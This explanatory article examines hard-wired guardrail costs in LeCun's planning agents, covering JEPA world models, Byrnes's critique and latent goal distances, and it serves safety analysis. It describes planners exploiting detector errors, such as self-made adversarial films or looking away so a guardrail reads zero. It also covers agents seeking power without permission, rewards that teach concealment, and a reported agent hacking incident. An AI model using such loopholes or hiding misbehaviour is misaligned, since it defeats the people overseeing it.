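# Hard-wired cost functions over learned representations: how they are specified and whether they keep their meaning

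## How an agent plans by minimizing costs over a learned state

Model-predictive control is a method of choosing actions by simulating them first. A controller predicts the situations that a sequence of actions would lead to and gives each one a cost, a number that is high when the situation is bad. It then looks for the sequence with the lowest total cost. Engineers have used this method for decades with states they defined themselves. The state of a harbour crane, for instance, might consist of the trolley's position, the cable's angle and the speed of each. A cost that penalizes a swinging load is then easy to write, because the angle is part of the state.

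Some proposed AI systems keep this planning method but learn the state from data. A neural network, the encoder, turns each observation (typically a camera image) into a vector of numbers, the latent state. A second network, the predictor, uses the current latent state and an action to predict the next latent state. Together, the encoder and predictor form a world model. Training, rather than a designer, determines what the individual numbers in a latent state stand for.

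The best-known proposal of this kind is Yann LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). It describes a complete agent in which part of the cost is built in and never changes. This fixed part holds the agent's basic drives, and it is also the natural place for guardrails, which are cost terms meant to rule out dangerous states.

Suppose a warehouse robot has a single guardrail, which is that it should not come within one metre of a person. If d is the distance in metres to the nearest person, the guardrail cost could be g = max(0, 1 − d), which is zero at a metre or more and rises to 1 on contact. Given d, this takes one line of code, but the robot's planner works on latent states, which have no entry for d.

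### One planning cycle

In LeCun's scheme a cycle begins with perception. The encoder turns the camera image x into a latent state, s[0] = Enc(x). A module named the actor then proposes a sequence of actions a[0], a[1] and so on, which at first may be no better than a guess. The predictor works out the effect of each action in turn:

s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t])

Each output becomes the next input, so a plan of twenty actions yields a chain of twenty predicted latent states before the robot has moved at all. The cost module scores every state in the chain, and the score of the plan is generally the sum over all T of them:

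F = C(s[1]) + C(s[2]) + … + C(s[T])

The actor changes the actions to lower F, reruns the simulation, and repeats until it settles on a low-cost plan. The agent sends only the first action, or the first few, to the motors. Then the camera takes a new image and the cycle starts over. Meanwhile, the agent stores the states and their costs in a short-term memory and later uses them to train part of the cost.

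The agent discards most of a plan after a step or two because prediction errors accumulate over the plan's steps. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-authored, describes a trade-off in which a longer horizon gives the planner more foresight but also more accumulated error. Replanning frequently from a fresh observation limits that error.

The sum runs over every predicted state, which is important for a guardrail. Suppose the direct route takes the robot past a packer, at distances of 1.8, 1.2, 0.7 and 1.3 metres over four steps. The guardrail costs are then 0, 0, 0.3 and 0, so the planner penalizes the close pass even though the plan ends at a safe distance. A planner that scored only the final state would give the same plan a guardrail cost of zero.

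The check is only as accurate as the prediction. LeCun explains the cycle for the simple case in which each action has one predictable outcome, and adds that real situations are less predictable because the world may be random, the latent state may leave out something relevant, or the model may be inaccurate for lack of data. If a person is about to step out from behind a shelf and the predicted states do not represent that person, g stays at zero for the whole plan.

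The agent can also act without this kind of check. Planning ties up its single world model, which it can use for only one task at a time. LeCun therefore adds a faster mode, which he compares to the quick, intuitive "System 1" described by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Training adjusts a policy module until its action for a given state is close to the one that planning found. The module then produces actions directly from the latent state, without using the world model or the cost to select them. A guardrail constrains these actions only indirectly, through the plans that the module learned to imitate.

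### Two ways of finding a cheaper plan

Planners commonly lower F in one of two ways. Gradient descent exploits the fact that the predictor and the cost are differentiable, i.e. a small change in any action produces a small change in the total that a computer can calculate. The calculation runs backwards through the chain of predictions, by the same back-propagation that trains neural networks, and yields for each action the direction in which F rises fastest. The planner then moves every action slightly the other way:

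a[t] ← a[t] − η ∂F/∂a[t]

where η is a small step size. The networks stay as they are and only the actions change.

Gradient-based planning works well when the cost is smooth, so the form of a guardrail matters. If the engineer had written it as a rule that returns 1 inside a metre and 0 outside, its slope would be zero almost everywhere, and the gradient would not show which way to steer. The sloping version g works better because, inside the metre, its value falls as the distance increases. For costs with jumps, LeCun suggests methods that need no gradient, such as tree search or simulated annealing.

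The cross-entropy method is a popular choice among these. It draws, say, three hundred random action sequences from a bell-shaped distribution, simulates them all and keeps the thirty with the lowest cost. It then fits the distribution to the average and spread of those thirty, draws a new batch, and repeats the process until the samples cluster around one plan. Maes and colleagues plan this way. The method needs only the cost's value, but it has to simulate many more plans.

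Either search favours plans that score low, whether their true cost is low or the cost function underestimates it. The more thorough the search, the more likely it is to find a plan whose cost is underestimated.

### The parts of the cost

LeCun's cost is a sum of two parts, each of them a weighted sum of smaller costs:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s)

TC(s) = v₁TC₁(s) + v₂TC₂(s) + … + vₗTCₗ(s)

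IC, the intrinsic cost, measures the agent's momentary "discomfort". Its terms cover things like mechanical overload or a low battery, and the guardrail g would be one of them. TC is the trainable cost, or critic. Another module, the configurator, sets the weights u and v. It takes input from all the other modules and configures them for the task at hand. When the robot has to recharge, for example, the configurator might raise the weight on energy and lower the weight on speed.

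The intrinsic cost is hard-wired. LeCun says it must be immutable, so that neither learning nor outside modification can change it, to prevent an "uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". He also argues that giving an agent an objective is simpler than programming each behaviour, which requires the designer to specify the behaviour completely and can fail under unexpected conditions. An agent with an objective can adapt its actions to satisfy it when circumstances change. In the warehouse, the designer doesn't have to foresee every aisle and pallet if g applies to every state the planner evaluates.

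A guardrail in a weighted sum penalizes coming close to a person but does not forbid it, though the word "guardrail" may suggest a prohibition. Suppose the direct route past the packer has a total guardrail cost of 0.3, as above, and a detour with no close pass costs 2 units more in time and energy. With a guardrail weight of 10, the direct route carries a penalty of 3, so the planner takes the detour. With a weight of 5, the penalty is 1.5, so the planner sends the robot past the packer at seventy centimetres. An engineer who wants a prohibition has to impose it, either by making the weight enormous or by instructing the planner to discard every plan in which g rises above zero.

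Each intrinsic cost term also has a weight, which the configurator sets. So although the functions IC₁ to ICₖ are immutable, the configurator can change how much each one contributes to the total. It could effectively disable the guardrail by setting its weight close to zero, without altering the guardrail function itself. This could probably be fixed, for example by preventing the configurator from changing the weights of safety terms. A harder problem is that the functions take their input, s, from a trained encoder, and further training can change what the encoder puts into s.

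The critic exists because simulation is costly and the horizon is short. Its job is to estimate, from a state now, how high the intrinsic cost will be later. For this the agent's memory holds triplets of a time τ, the latent state at that time, and its intrinsic cost. In the simplest version, training takes a stored state together with the intrinsic cost recorded some interval δ afterwards, and adjusts the critic to make the squared error

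‖IC(s[τ+δ]) − TC(s[τ])‖²

as small as possible. If people often come out of a certain doorway, the robot's critic would come to give a high cost to states near that doorway, even while nobody is within a metre and g is zero. The critic also lets the configurator direct the agent towards subgoals. Although only the intrinsic cost is hard-wired, it thus supplies the targets from which the learned part takes its values, and an intrinsic cost that measures the wrong thing would teach the critic to anticipate the wrong thing.

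### Where the latent state comes from

LeCun proposes building the world model with a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which trains a network to predict latent states instead of pixels. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation in *Dædalus* with the Google executive James Manyika, he explains that a video contains too much detail for anyone to predict every pixel of the next frame. Scientists deal with the same problem by using a less detailed description. The ideal gas law, for example, relates the pressure of a gas to its temperature and volume and ignores the position of each molecule. A JEPA learns such a description by itself. Its encoder should retain as much information about the observation as possible, except for what the predictor cannot predict.

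This criterion removes flicker and texture that a planner does not need. But it selects information by predictability rather than importance to safety, so it may also remove information that a guardrail needs about people, who are among the less predictable things in a warehouse.

During training, the encoder maps two successive images to the states s[t] and s[t+1]. The predictor receives s[t] and the action taken between the two images, and predicts the next state, ŝ[t+1]. The prediction loss is the squared distance between the predicted and encoded states, ‖ŝ[t+1] − s[t+1]‖², and training adjusts both networks to reduce it.

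If this loss is used alone, the encoder can map every image to the same vector and the predictor can repeat that vector, which brings the loss to zero. This failure is called collapse. A planner using a collapsed encoder could not tell states apart, and g or any other cost over the latent state would be constant. Researchers have prevented collapse in several ways. DINO-WM, one of the earlier world models of this type, uses a frozen image encoder from another project, while PLDM trains its own encoder with a loss whose seven terms are hard to balance.

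LeWorldModel (LeWM), the system of Maes and colleagues, needs two terms:

L = ‖ŝ[t+1] − s[t+1]‖² + λ · SIGReg(S)

S is a batch of latent states, λ is a weight that Maes and colleagues set to 0.1, and SIGReg is a penalty that grows as the batch departs from a standard Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread in every direction. Testing the shape of a distribution directly is difficult in hundreds of dimensions, so SIGReg projects the latent states onto 1,024 random directions and tests whether the numbers along each direction follow a bell curve. The Cramér–Wold theorem guarantees that a distribution is Gaussian as a whole if it is Gaussian along every direction.

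*Adaptive Latent Capacity for World Models* (2026) describes the one-dimensional test as a comparison of two functions. The first is the average of exp(iτ u·s) over the batch, where u is the direction and τ runs over a range of frequencies. The second is the value that a standard Gaussian would give, exp(−τ²/2). If the encoder collapses, all the latent states s are equal, so the average has size 1 at every τ. The Gaussian value drops quickly towards zero, which makes the gap, and therefore the penalty, large. Training can make the penalty small only by spreading the latent states out, while the prediction loss pushes the encoder to spread them in a way that the predictor can follow.

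LeWM is a small model with about 15 million parameters that trains on one graphics processor in a few hours. It learns from recorded images and actions, without a reward signal. Maes and colleagues report that it plans up to 48 times faster than world models built on large pretrained encoders, and that its success rate is 18% higher than PLDM's on Push-T, a task in which an agent pushes a block into a target position. *Sub-JEPA* (2026) modifies LeWM's Gaussian penalty by applying it within several fixed random subspaces, and *AnyGoal* (2026) includes LeWM in a comparison of world models as a recent example of a JEPA that learns its encoder and predictor together.

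Neither loss term refers to people or metres. A standard Gaussian is the same in every direction, so the Gaussian penalty favours no axis over another, and there is no reason to expect distance to a person to have its own coordinate. The latent state may well still contain this information, but someone has to fit a function to extract it. Maes and colleagues recover physical quantities from LeWM's latent states with small functions of this kind, called read-outs, which they fit after training.

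LeWM also does not test the rest of LeCun's architecture. Its planner has no intrinsic cost, critic or configurator. Its only cost is the squared distance between the last predicted latent state and the encoding of a goal image. Because this cost applies only to the last state, a robot planning this way would ignore the close pass in the third step of the warehouse example.

### The claim of safety by design

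The argument for the safety of such agents contrasts them with chatbots. A large language model behaves acceptably because its developers have fine-tuned it, that is, trained it further to make unwanted answers less likely, but rare or hostile inputs can still produce those answers. Before acting, a planning agent predicts the consequences of its possible plans, applies the guardrails to each whole predicted trajectory, and passes over plans that violate them. Because the guardrails are not learned, later training cannot weaken them. On this view, such agents, which LeCun calls objective-driven systems, are controllable and safe by design.

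LeCun made parts of this case at an industrial AI event in Seoul on 12 October 2026. *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026) quotes him as saying that any system that acts has to be able to "predict the consequences of its own actions", and reports that he asked how anyone could otherwise make sure that it would act safely. According to *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (金融界, 2026), a report on a Chinese financial site, he said that language models are open to jailbreaks and that fine-tuning alone can hardly constrain them completely, whereas future objective-driven systems could assess safety constraints before they carry out an operation. He seems less worried about current models in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), a Korean report of the same day, which has him saying that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, and that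 with proper safety standards AI is safer to develop than jet aircraft. The two accounts are consistent if he meant that fine-tuning helps but is not enough.

He had been blunter in an interview published on 1 October, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). He called the year's incidents with runaway AI agents, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face, "totally preventable", and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test software. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. His remark is about containment, so it isn't evidence for or against guardrail costs, but it describes rather well how we should expect a cost-minimizing agent to behave. Such an agent does what its cost function specifies, so if g measures distance poorly, the robot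 will stay a metre away from the wrong thing.

LeCun told Meta in November 2025 that he was leaving, and he raised a reported one billion dollars in seed funding for AMI Labs, the company that is to build these systems (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He is its executive chairman. The Paris-based company is developing JEPA world models for industry, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, and the Seoul coverage. It aims to build a system that plans its own work and solves new tasks without separate instruction for each (김, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "차세대 AI는 실세계 이해해야…韓 연구 협력 확장"*). The technology is still in development, and 金融界 notes that reliable prediction and planning in complex real settings have yet to be shown. LeCun conceded in Seoul that building in the safety checks is not simple either, but insisted that engineering can solve the problem.

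## What the built-in costs are supposed to measure

Every term of the intrinsic cost takes some part of the agent's state as input. LeCun names more than a dozen drives that these terms might implement, many of them modelled on animals. A robot's cost might be low when its battery is full, when it stands up, when it meets a new situation, or when people nearby are joyful or praise it. The cost might rise when the robot is mechanically overloaded, is near fire, or wields a dangerous tool, or when a person is in pain. These drives need very different inputs, and an engineer can write only some of the terms by hand.

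### Drives with and without a sensor

A battery gauge returns a number whose meaning the engineer knows. If b is the charge as a fraction of a full battery, a "hunger" term could be max(0, 0.2 − b), which is zero above 20 per cent and rises as the charge falls below that. Force sensors, thermometers and current meters allow equally simple terms for overload, heat and power consumption. LeCun wants curiosity to drive the agent towards situations that its world model predicts badly. This doesn't need a separate sensor, because the agent can compute its own prediction error.

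Some built-in costs are supposed to measure things that no instrument measures, such as another person's joy. A camera can record a face, but nobody knows how to write by hand a function that determines from the image whether the person is happy. Pain in other people, praise and human company raise the same problem. So do dangerous tools. A sensor in the gripper can weigh a box cutter, but it cannot detect that the object is a blade or that somebody's hand is next to it.

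| Drive | Possible input | Trained detector needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Low battery, high power consumption | Charge and current gauges | No |
| Force overload, heat at the robot's body | Force sensors, thermometer | No |
| Standing up | Joint and tilt sensors | No |
| Curiosity | The world model's prediction error | No |
| Fire on the other side of a room | Camera | Yes |
| Human company, praise | Camera, microphone | Yes |
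| Joy or pain in people nearby | Camera, microphone | Yes |
| Wielding a dangerous tool | Camera, gripper sensors | Yes |
| Staying one metre from people | Range sensor for the distance, camera for the person | Yes, to recognize people |

The warehouse guardrail needs both kinds of input. A laser rangefinder measures the distance to the nearest surface very accurately, but in a warehouse that surface is usually a shelf or a pallet. If g used this distance alone, the robot would be penalized whenever it went to pick up a box, so g also needs a way to recognize people. The operator could give every worker a radio tag that a sensor can detect, but a visitor without a tag would be unprotected. Otherwise g needs a trained detector, which is much easier to build for people than for joy because human raters rarely disagree about whether an image contains a person.

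The gauge shows only the battery's present charge, but the planner scores future states, so the agent must also predict the charge. If the world model mixes the charge into its latent state, the engineer needs a read-out for the battery too. A simpler solution is to keep the gauge reading as a separate, labelled number and predict it separately. LeCun's suggestion to give the agent a model of itself, apart from its model of the world, would suit this purpose. He suggests this because the effects of an action on the agent's own body are easier to predict. If a read-out does prove necessary, the gauge supplies a correct label for every moment of the robot's life, whereas labels for joy have to come from people.

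### An untrained cost with trained parts

LeCun requires the built-in cost terms to be untrained. The terms that protect the robot can meet this requirement, but most of the terms that protect people need a trained detector before they can measure anything.

One way to reconcile this with his requirement is to train the detector in advance and freeze it before the robot starts work. "Hard-wired" would then describe a function whose training has stopped rather than one an engineer wrote. This weakens the case for safety by design, because the detector would keep any errors it had when it was frozen, even though later training could not alter it.

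When a task calls for a certain relationship between objects ("is the nut set on the screw?"), LeCun suggests training a transformer, a common type of neural network, for the critic to measure how far the world is from that condition. For the intrinsic cost, he recommends adjusting only the weights of its terms, because complex modulation might make the basic drives, including the terms that implement guardrails, hard to control.

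This division is sensible for a battery term but works less well for the warehouse, where whether a person is within a metre of the robot also depends on a relationship between objects. The guardrail seems to need the kind of network that LeCun assigns to the critic, but kept fixed like his intrinsic cost.

LeCun doesn't discuss this conflict. Near the end of the paper he lists what the proposal lacks: whether a hierarchical JEPA can learn from video, how the actor should search for plans, how the memory should work, and above all how the configurator chooses subgoals. How to specify the intrinsic cost is not on the list, though he says the list is incomplete. A forum analysis from soon after the paper's release, *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, does point out that he leaves open both what the guardrail terms are and how the configurator would learn to modulate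 them.

### Byrnes's critique

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes wrote the most detailed criticism of the intrinsic cost, *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). He argues that nobody knows what code to put in this module to make the agent both highly capable and reliably concerned with human welfare.

His first argument is that a drive can give an agent an incentive to act without people's permission even when its sensor is accurate. If a capable agent has a cost for low battery and predicts that its owners may decide not to recharge it, plans that secure a power supply without their permission have a lower expected cost. Pain and curiosity create similar incentives, since people might damage the agent or give it nothing new to do. This is a case of instrumental convergence, in which very different goals make the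 same means useful, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources.

Byrnes argues that leaving these drives out may not work, because an agent may need curiosity to learn at all, and useful goals, such as designing a better solar cell, create the same incentives. He says treating the agent well, as an employer treats a hungry and curious but pleasant employee, may not be enough either. Such employees also have motives like kindness, which the agent would lack unless someone built them in. The argument applies to an agent that can model its owners' decisions and plan around them, which a warehouse robot that looks twenty steps ahead cannot do.

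The second argument concerns the drives that are meant to supply kindness. LeCun gives them only a few phrases, so Byrnes has to guess how an engineer would implement them, and says so. In his reconstruction, a robot with a camera and microphone first moves about more or less at random. Human raters then look at frames of its video and answer five questions on a scale from 1 to 10: whether the robot is interacting with people, whether people nearby are experiencing joy, whether it is in human company, whether someone is praising it, and whether someone is in pain. If q₁ to q₅ are the ratings, the frame's score is a weighted sum in which pain counts negatively:

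P = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + w₃q₃ + w₄q₄ − w₅q₅

The engineer trains a neural network to predict P from a frame, freezes it, and places it in the intrinsic cost, where a high score means a low cost. Byrnes calls this network the Prosociality Score Model.

He then describes a situation that the network would rate very highly. The agent has strapped people into beds and keeps them on heroin and morphine drips, and in their delirium they repeatedly thank it. The agent is in company and interacting with people who seem joyful and praise it, and nobody is in pain. The network would give the wrong answer here even if it worked correctly, because the five questions leave out consent and everything else that is wrong with the scene.

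Some commenters objected that certain theories of welfare would count these people as better off. Byrnes answered that he had not been predicting this outcome, which was one of a nearly infinite number of odd cases in which the classifier gives results nobody wants. Even someone who approved of the drips, he argued, would therefore have no good reason to expect them.

### Why a planner finds the errors

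The reconstructed agent relies on two learned functions in situations unlike those they were trained on. The classifier has to extend its ratings from the early video to everything the agent may encounter later. The critic has to extend its estimates from recorded intrinsic costs to untried plans. Machine-learning researchers call this out-of-distribution generalization, and networks often do it badly.

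Planning makes this problem worse because the search favours plans whose cost is underestimated. Let ĝ = g + e be a detector's estimate of the guardrail cost, where g is the true cost and e is the error. Even if e averages zero over ordinary plans, the planner picks the plan with the most negative error among those with similar true costs.

In the earlier warehouse example, a penalty of 3 on the direct route past the packer made the planner choose a detour that cost 2 units more. Now suppose the person detector misses the packer in one of every thousand variants of the direct route. If a search simulates 3,000 variants and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. A variant with a miss carries no penalty, so its cost is 2 units lower than the detour's. The planner therefore chooses it, and the packer is not protected even though the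 detector is right 99.9 per cent of the time. Real errors are not independent. For example, a detector that fails on crouching people may miss a crouching packer on every route but never miss a standing one.

Byrnes gives a stranger example for the classifier. An agent might find that films of happy people also produce high scores. While editing its own films, it might discover a texture that makes the score abnormally high, and then play that film in a loop. It would have found an adversarial example (an input that causes a network to give a badly wrong output) for one of its own networks. A planner that uses gradients could do this quite directly, since it follows the slope of the cost back through the classifier, and researchers construct adversarial examples with much the same calculation. But the planner has less freedom than researchers do, because it can change only its actions, and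 so can reach only states that the predictor gives for some sequence of actions. Experiments would have to show how often planners run into such errors in practice.

The search exploits the critic's errors in the same way. A plan may look excellent only because it is unlike anything the critic was trained on and the critic underestimates its later cost. An obvious remedy is an extra penalty on unfamiliar states. Byrnes sees some promise in this, but thinks the simplest versions would stop the agent from learning new things or doing research. That is a serious objection for a system meant to do science, but in a warehouse robot, a reluctance to try unfamiliar manoeuvres near people would be an advantage.

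### Labelling latent states

A commenter objected that LeCun's intrinsic cost takes latent states as input, not pixels. Byrnes agreed that this could help the classifier. A good encoder may give similar latent states to a person in overalls and a person in a coat, even if their images share few pixels, so a detector trained on one would also work on the other. He didn't think this would eliminate the classifier's problem, and the critic's problem would not change.

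He also thinks latent inputs make the labels harder to obtain, because a latent state may encode how the agent is thinking about a scene as well as what the scene contains. His example is a person who feels physically good but is psychologically distressed. The right label would presumably be a low cost when the agent is attending to the comfort and a high cost when it is attending to the distress. A human rater cannot tell which of these a vector of numbers represents without interpretability research, which tries to work out what the numbers inside a network stand for.

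Whether a rating of an image can also serve as a label for its latent state depends on the architecture. In a small world model such as LeWM, it can, because the encoder processes each image the same way whatever the task. In LeCun's full design, the configurator prepares the perception module to extract whatever matters for the current task, so the same view of a packer could produce one latent state while the robot is fetching a box and another while it is looking for a free aisle. A label collected during one task might not suit the other.

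Predicted states are also hard to label because there is no image to show a rater. The engineer can let the robot carry out a plan and then rate the resulting image, but this yields labels only for plans the robot has executed. It provides none for the plans nobody wants to execute, which need labels most.

Byrnes ended his answer by saying he didn't see how an immutable module could continue to read the latent variables if they keep changing as the world model learns.

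In one of the thread's several replies to the labelling problem, a commenter proposed separate networks that translate latent states into text, so that people could read what a state represents without studying the model's internal circuits. He recalled this as part of LeCun's idea but couldn't find it in the paper, and he didn't know how to train the translators alongside the critic. Text would make some errors obvious, such as a state near the packer being translated as "empty aisle". But the translator is itself a read-out that someone has to train on examples, and it may be wrong about unfamiliar states. People also can't read the translations of thousands of candidate plans before the robot moves.

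Another commenter asked why Byrnes assumed supervised learning, in which people label every example, and suggested training a model to predict text and video and then asking it how a human would feel in a given situation. Byrnes objected that a pure video predictor can only predict the next frame. A third participant suggested a more workable version, which was to take the embeddings of a trained video predictor (its internal vectors, much like latent states) and fit a simple classifier of human feelings on a modest number of labelled clips. Byrnes said that this was more or less what he had meant all along. Starting from a pretrained model is standard practice, and in his opinion the hard problem is elsewhere. He is right that pretraining does not stop the planner's search for errors. But it reduces the number of labels needed and makes his reconstruction look much more like something one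 could attach to a JEPA.

Participants in the earlier discussion of *Safety Implications* disagreed about how readable such a system would be. *Safety Implications* itself is optimistic. The agent plans explicitly, so if people can decode the states in its world model, they can check a plan for catastrophes before the agent acts. One commenter replied that the world model is still a big pile of vectors, and asked how anyone could reliably identify what represents human beings in a model whose contents may shift. Another thought that decoding it would be extraordinarily hard, but even harder in other designs. On all three views, safety depends on decoding the world model reliably.

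### How much depends on the reconstruction

The scene with the drips depends heavily on Byrnes's guess that the cost rates momentary signs of joy and praise. A different rubric could penalize restraining or intoxicating people. One commenter suggested predicting how people today, properly informed and free of manipulation, would judge the outcome of a plan. Byrnes agreed that such changes would improve the proposal. A better rubric answers his claim that LeCun's sketch as written would almost certainly produce a dangerous agent, but not his separate claim that nobody has a replacement that gives strong reason to expect a safe one.

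The film example works only if the classifier cannot tell people on a screen from people in the room. This is plausible if the classifier rates single frames, but less plausible if its input is a good model of the room.

The argument about the planner's search requires far fewer assumptions. It applies to any cost term with a learned detector, whether the detector reads pixels or latent states, including the person detector in g. The problem with the critic doesn't depend on the reconstruction, because LeCun specifies that the critic learns from recorded costs. His design limits the damage by having the intrinsic cost score every predicted state directly, so the planner relies on the critic alone only for what happens after the last predicted state. Within the plan, an overoptimistic critic can still outweigh a guardrail that has a modest weight.

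Byrnes also wants strong reason to trust an agent that can do scientific research at a human level, and he says research on such agents should stop until somebody has solved the problem. A low measured accident rate may be enough for a robot with one narrow guardrail, and engineers can lower that rate by training a detector on labelled failures.

### LeCun's answers and Byrnes's later work

LeCun made the same safety claim well before the Seoul event, in an MIT talk reported in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety* (2023) and in the slides of a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (2024). In *Steering the future of AI*, Digital Watch's summary of another talk, he bases his comparison with aircraft on careful engineering and regulation.

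LeCun was more specific about the guardrails in a LinkedIn post he wrote while still at Meta, in response to a proposal by Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, to give AI something like maternal instincts. According to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital for keeping AI under human control*, he considers two guardrails essential, submission to humans and empathy, and would add many simple ones, such as not running people over. All of these are drives without a sensor. To submit to people, for example, an agent must be able to recognize a person, an instruction, and what would count as obeying it. In the post, LeCun explains more about what the costs should achieve than about how they would measure it.

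The comparison with aircraft is a better answer to Byrnes because it implies that engineers will find the errors by testing and fix them one at a time. Byrnes expects this to fail for capable agents, because when engineers close one loophole, the planner will search for another. Testing and fixing is more likely to work in a place like a warehouse, where the robot faces a small range of situations and cannot create new ones.

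In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (December 2025), Byrnes still calls LeCun's treatment of the intrinsic cost "cursory and flawed", though he credits LeCun with having a proposal at all, which most researchers in the area do not. (A reward function is a cost function with the sign reversed.) He illustrates the difficulty with lying. A penalty for lying amounts to a penalty for getting caught lying, because it applies only when something detects the lie, even though the first sounds like a good idea and the second like a bad one.

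The companion post, *Reward Function Design* (2025), generalizes the point. Byrnes calls rewards "behaviorist" if they depend only on visible actions and the state of the outside world, and he expects them to teach a capable agent to hide its misbehaviour. He would prefer rewards that also depend on what the agent is thinking. In 2023 he had treated the agent's own conceptions in the latent state as a complication for labelling, but by 2025 he wanted the reward to use them.

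The post also uses a spider to illustrate the limits of a hard-wired detector. Evolution could build a circuit that responds to a large spider in view, but not one that responds directly to the knowledge that a spider is somewhere behind you. If fear depended on that circuit alone, you could stop being afraid by closing your eyes. Byrnes thinks the brain avoids this with a learned predictor that extends the fear response from seen spiders to unseen ones.

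The warehouse robot could have the same weakness. If it turns its camera to the wall, the next image won't show the packer, and an accurately predicted latent state may omit the packer too. A plan to look away and drive past would then have a guardrail cost of zero. LeCun proposes a world-state memory that could track people who are out of sight, but g would have to read that memory too.

Byrnes returns to the labelling problem in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026). A reward for sympathy requires concepts of human emotions that code outside the learned model can find and read, and he considers three ways to get them. The agent could have emotions like ours and learn to recognize other people's from its own. It could watch many videos of people, and programmers could then look for the emotion concepts it had formed and label them. Or programmers could write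 this part of the model by hand, which he considers somewhat incoherent because a concept of joy consists mostly of connections to faces, voices and situations, which have to be learned. He leans towards the second approach. All three would benefit from a detailed theory of human emotions, and he doesn't know how to get one soon.

Good labels would not be enough either. He writes that sympathy alone would still lead to people on heroin drips, so he would combine it with a reward for human approval, as he believes the brain does. The agent must also sympathize with every human being and not spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. He thinks ordinary machine learning is already adequate for some of the detectors involved, such as one for human speech, which is encouraging for a guardrail that only has to recognize people.

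Byrnes has not resolved whether programmers should keep updating the labels. If they continue, the agent will eventually reach situations, perhaps through new technology, in which the labels no longer match what the programmers intended. If they stop, the old labels lose their meaning as the agent's understanding of the world changes. Byrnes finds both outcomes hard to accept and tentatively leans towards continuing. For a detector inside the intrinsic cost, continuing would mean giving up the immutability that LeCun asks for.

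## Using distance to an example state as the cost

In most systems built so far, the user gives the planner a picture of the desired situation, so the system needs no labels or detectors. The planner then searches for actions whose predicted outcome resembles the picture.

To send the warehouse robot to a loading bay, for instance, an operator could take a photograph from inside the bay. The encoder turns the photograph into a latent state, s_goal, just as it does with live camera images. A plan of T steps then has the cost

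C = ‖s[T] − s_goal‖²

which adds up the squared differences between the two vectors, number by number. Nobody needs to know which numbers stand for the robot's position. If the predicted state matches the goal state in all of them, it matches in those too. LeWM and DINO-WM both plan with this cost, and V-JEPA 2, a world model trained on video, uses a variant that adds up absolute differences. Rotating the whole latent space also leaves the cost unchanged, which will matter once someone retrains the encoder.

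However, the planner can rarely reach a state that matches the goal image exactly, so it mostly has to rank outcomes that differ from it. It ranks them well only if outcomes closer to the goal in latent space are also closer in the respect that matters to the operator. Neither term of LeWM's training loss rewards this correspondence.

### How the distance flattens out

*Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumption on TwoRoom, a simulated task in which a dot must move from one room to another through a doorway. The image depends only on the dot's position, so this should be an easy case. LeWM reached the goal in 91% of trials when the goal image came from 25 steps ahead in a recording, but in only 27% when it came from 75 steps ahead. On Reacher, where a two-jointed arm must match a pose, success fell from almost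 100% at 25 steps to 81% at 100 steps.

Every failed TwoRoom run ended with the dot stuck in a region far from the goal. To find out why, the researchers placed the dot at each free position on a fine grid and computed the cost there. In one example, the cost within 12 pixels of the goal agreed well with the length of the path to it (a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement). Over the whole map, the correlation was −0.17. The cost had false low spots far from the goal, and a planner that entered one found no lower-cost state nearby.

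Prediction errors do not explain this. When the researchers replaced the learned predictor with the simulator, which made every predicted outcome exact, success at 75 steps was 19%, compared with 24% for the learned predictor on the same trials. More search hardly helped either, as using four times as many candidate plans raised the success rate by at most 3.2 percentage points on any of their four tasks.

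Some of the flattening follows from simple arithmetic, which Yu and Ye (2026), in *Time-to-Goal*, work out for the general case. Suppose LeWM's Gaussian penalty worked perfectly, so that each of the 192 numbers in a latent state had mean 0 and variance 1. The average squared distance between two states k steps apart would then be

D(k) = 384 − 2q(k)

where q(k) is the sum, over all 192 numbers, of the covariance between a number's value now and its value k steps later. For k = 0 this sum is 192 and the distance is zero. As k grows, the two states have less and less to do with each other, q(k) approaches zero, and D(k) levels off at 384. A state 100 steps from the goal then costs about as much as one 50 steps away, which leaves the planner without a direction. Yu and Ye found this pattern in recorded runs from two simulated mazes, where q changed less and less at longer separations while the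 rest of the expression hardly varied.

Other representations have this problem too. In *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) took pairs of neighbouring states from recorded data, one closer to a goal than the other, and measured how often latent distance picked the closer one. In navigation tasks, accuracy was near 100% right beside the goal but fell to between 50% and 59% within six links on a graph of recorded states, where guessing would give 50%. They tested six ways of representing the image, including V-JEPA 2 and raw pixels, and accuracy fell no faster with raw pixels than with V-JEPA 2. *LiND-JEPA* (2026) also shows latent distance levelling off on TwoRoom for both DINO-WM and LeWM.

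The latent states still contain the dot's position. You, Tao and colleagues applied three methods that draw a map using only each state's nearest neighbours, and all three recovered the layout of the two rooms. They conclude that the latent states lie near a curved surface, like a rolled-up sheet of paper. The squared distance is based on the straight line between two states, so it can be small even when they are far apart along the surface.

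### Information with little weight

Flattening is a problem when the goal is far away. Another problem arises even close to the goal, because the distance depends on everything in the image, and the part that matters may contribute very little to it.

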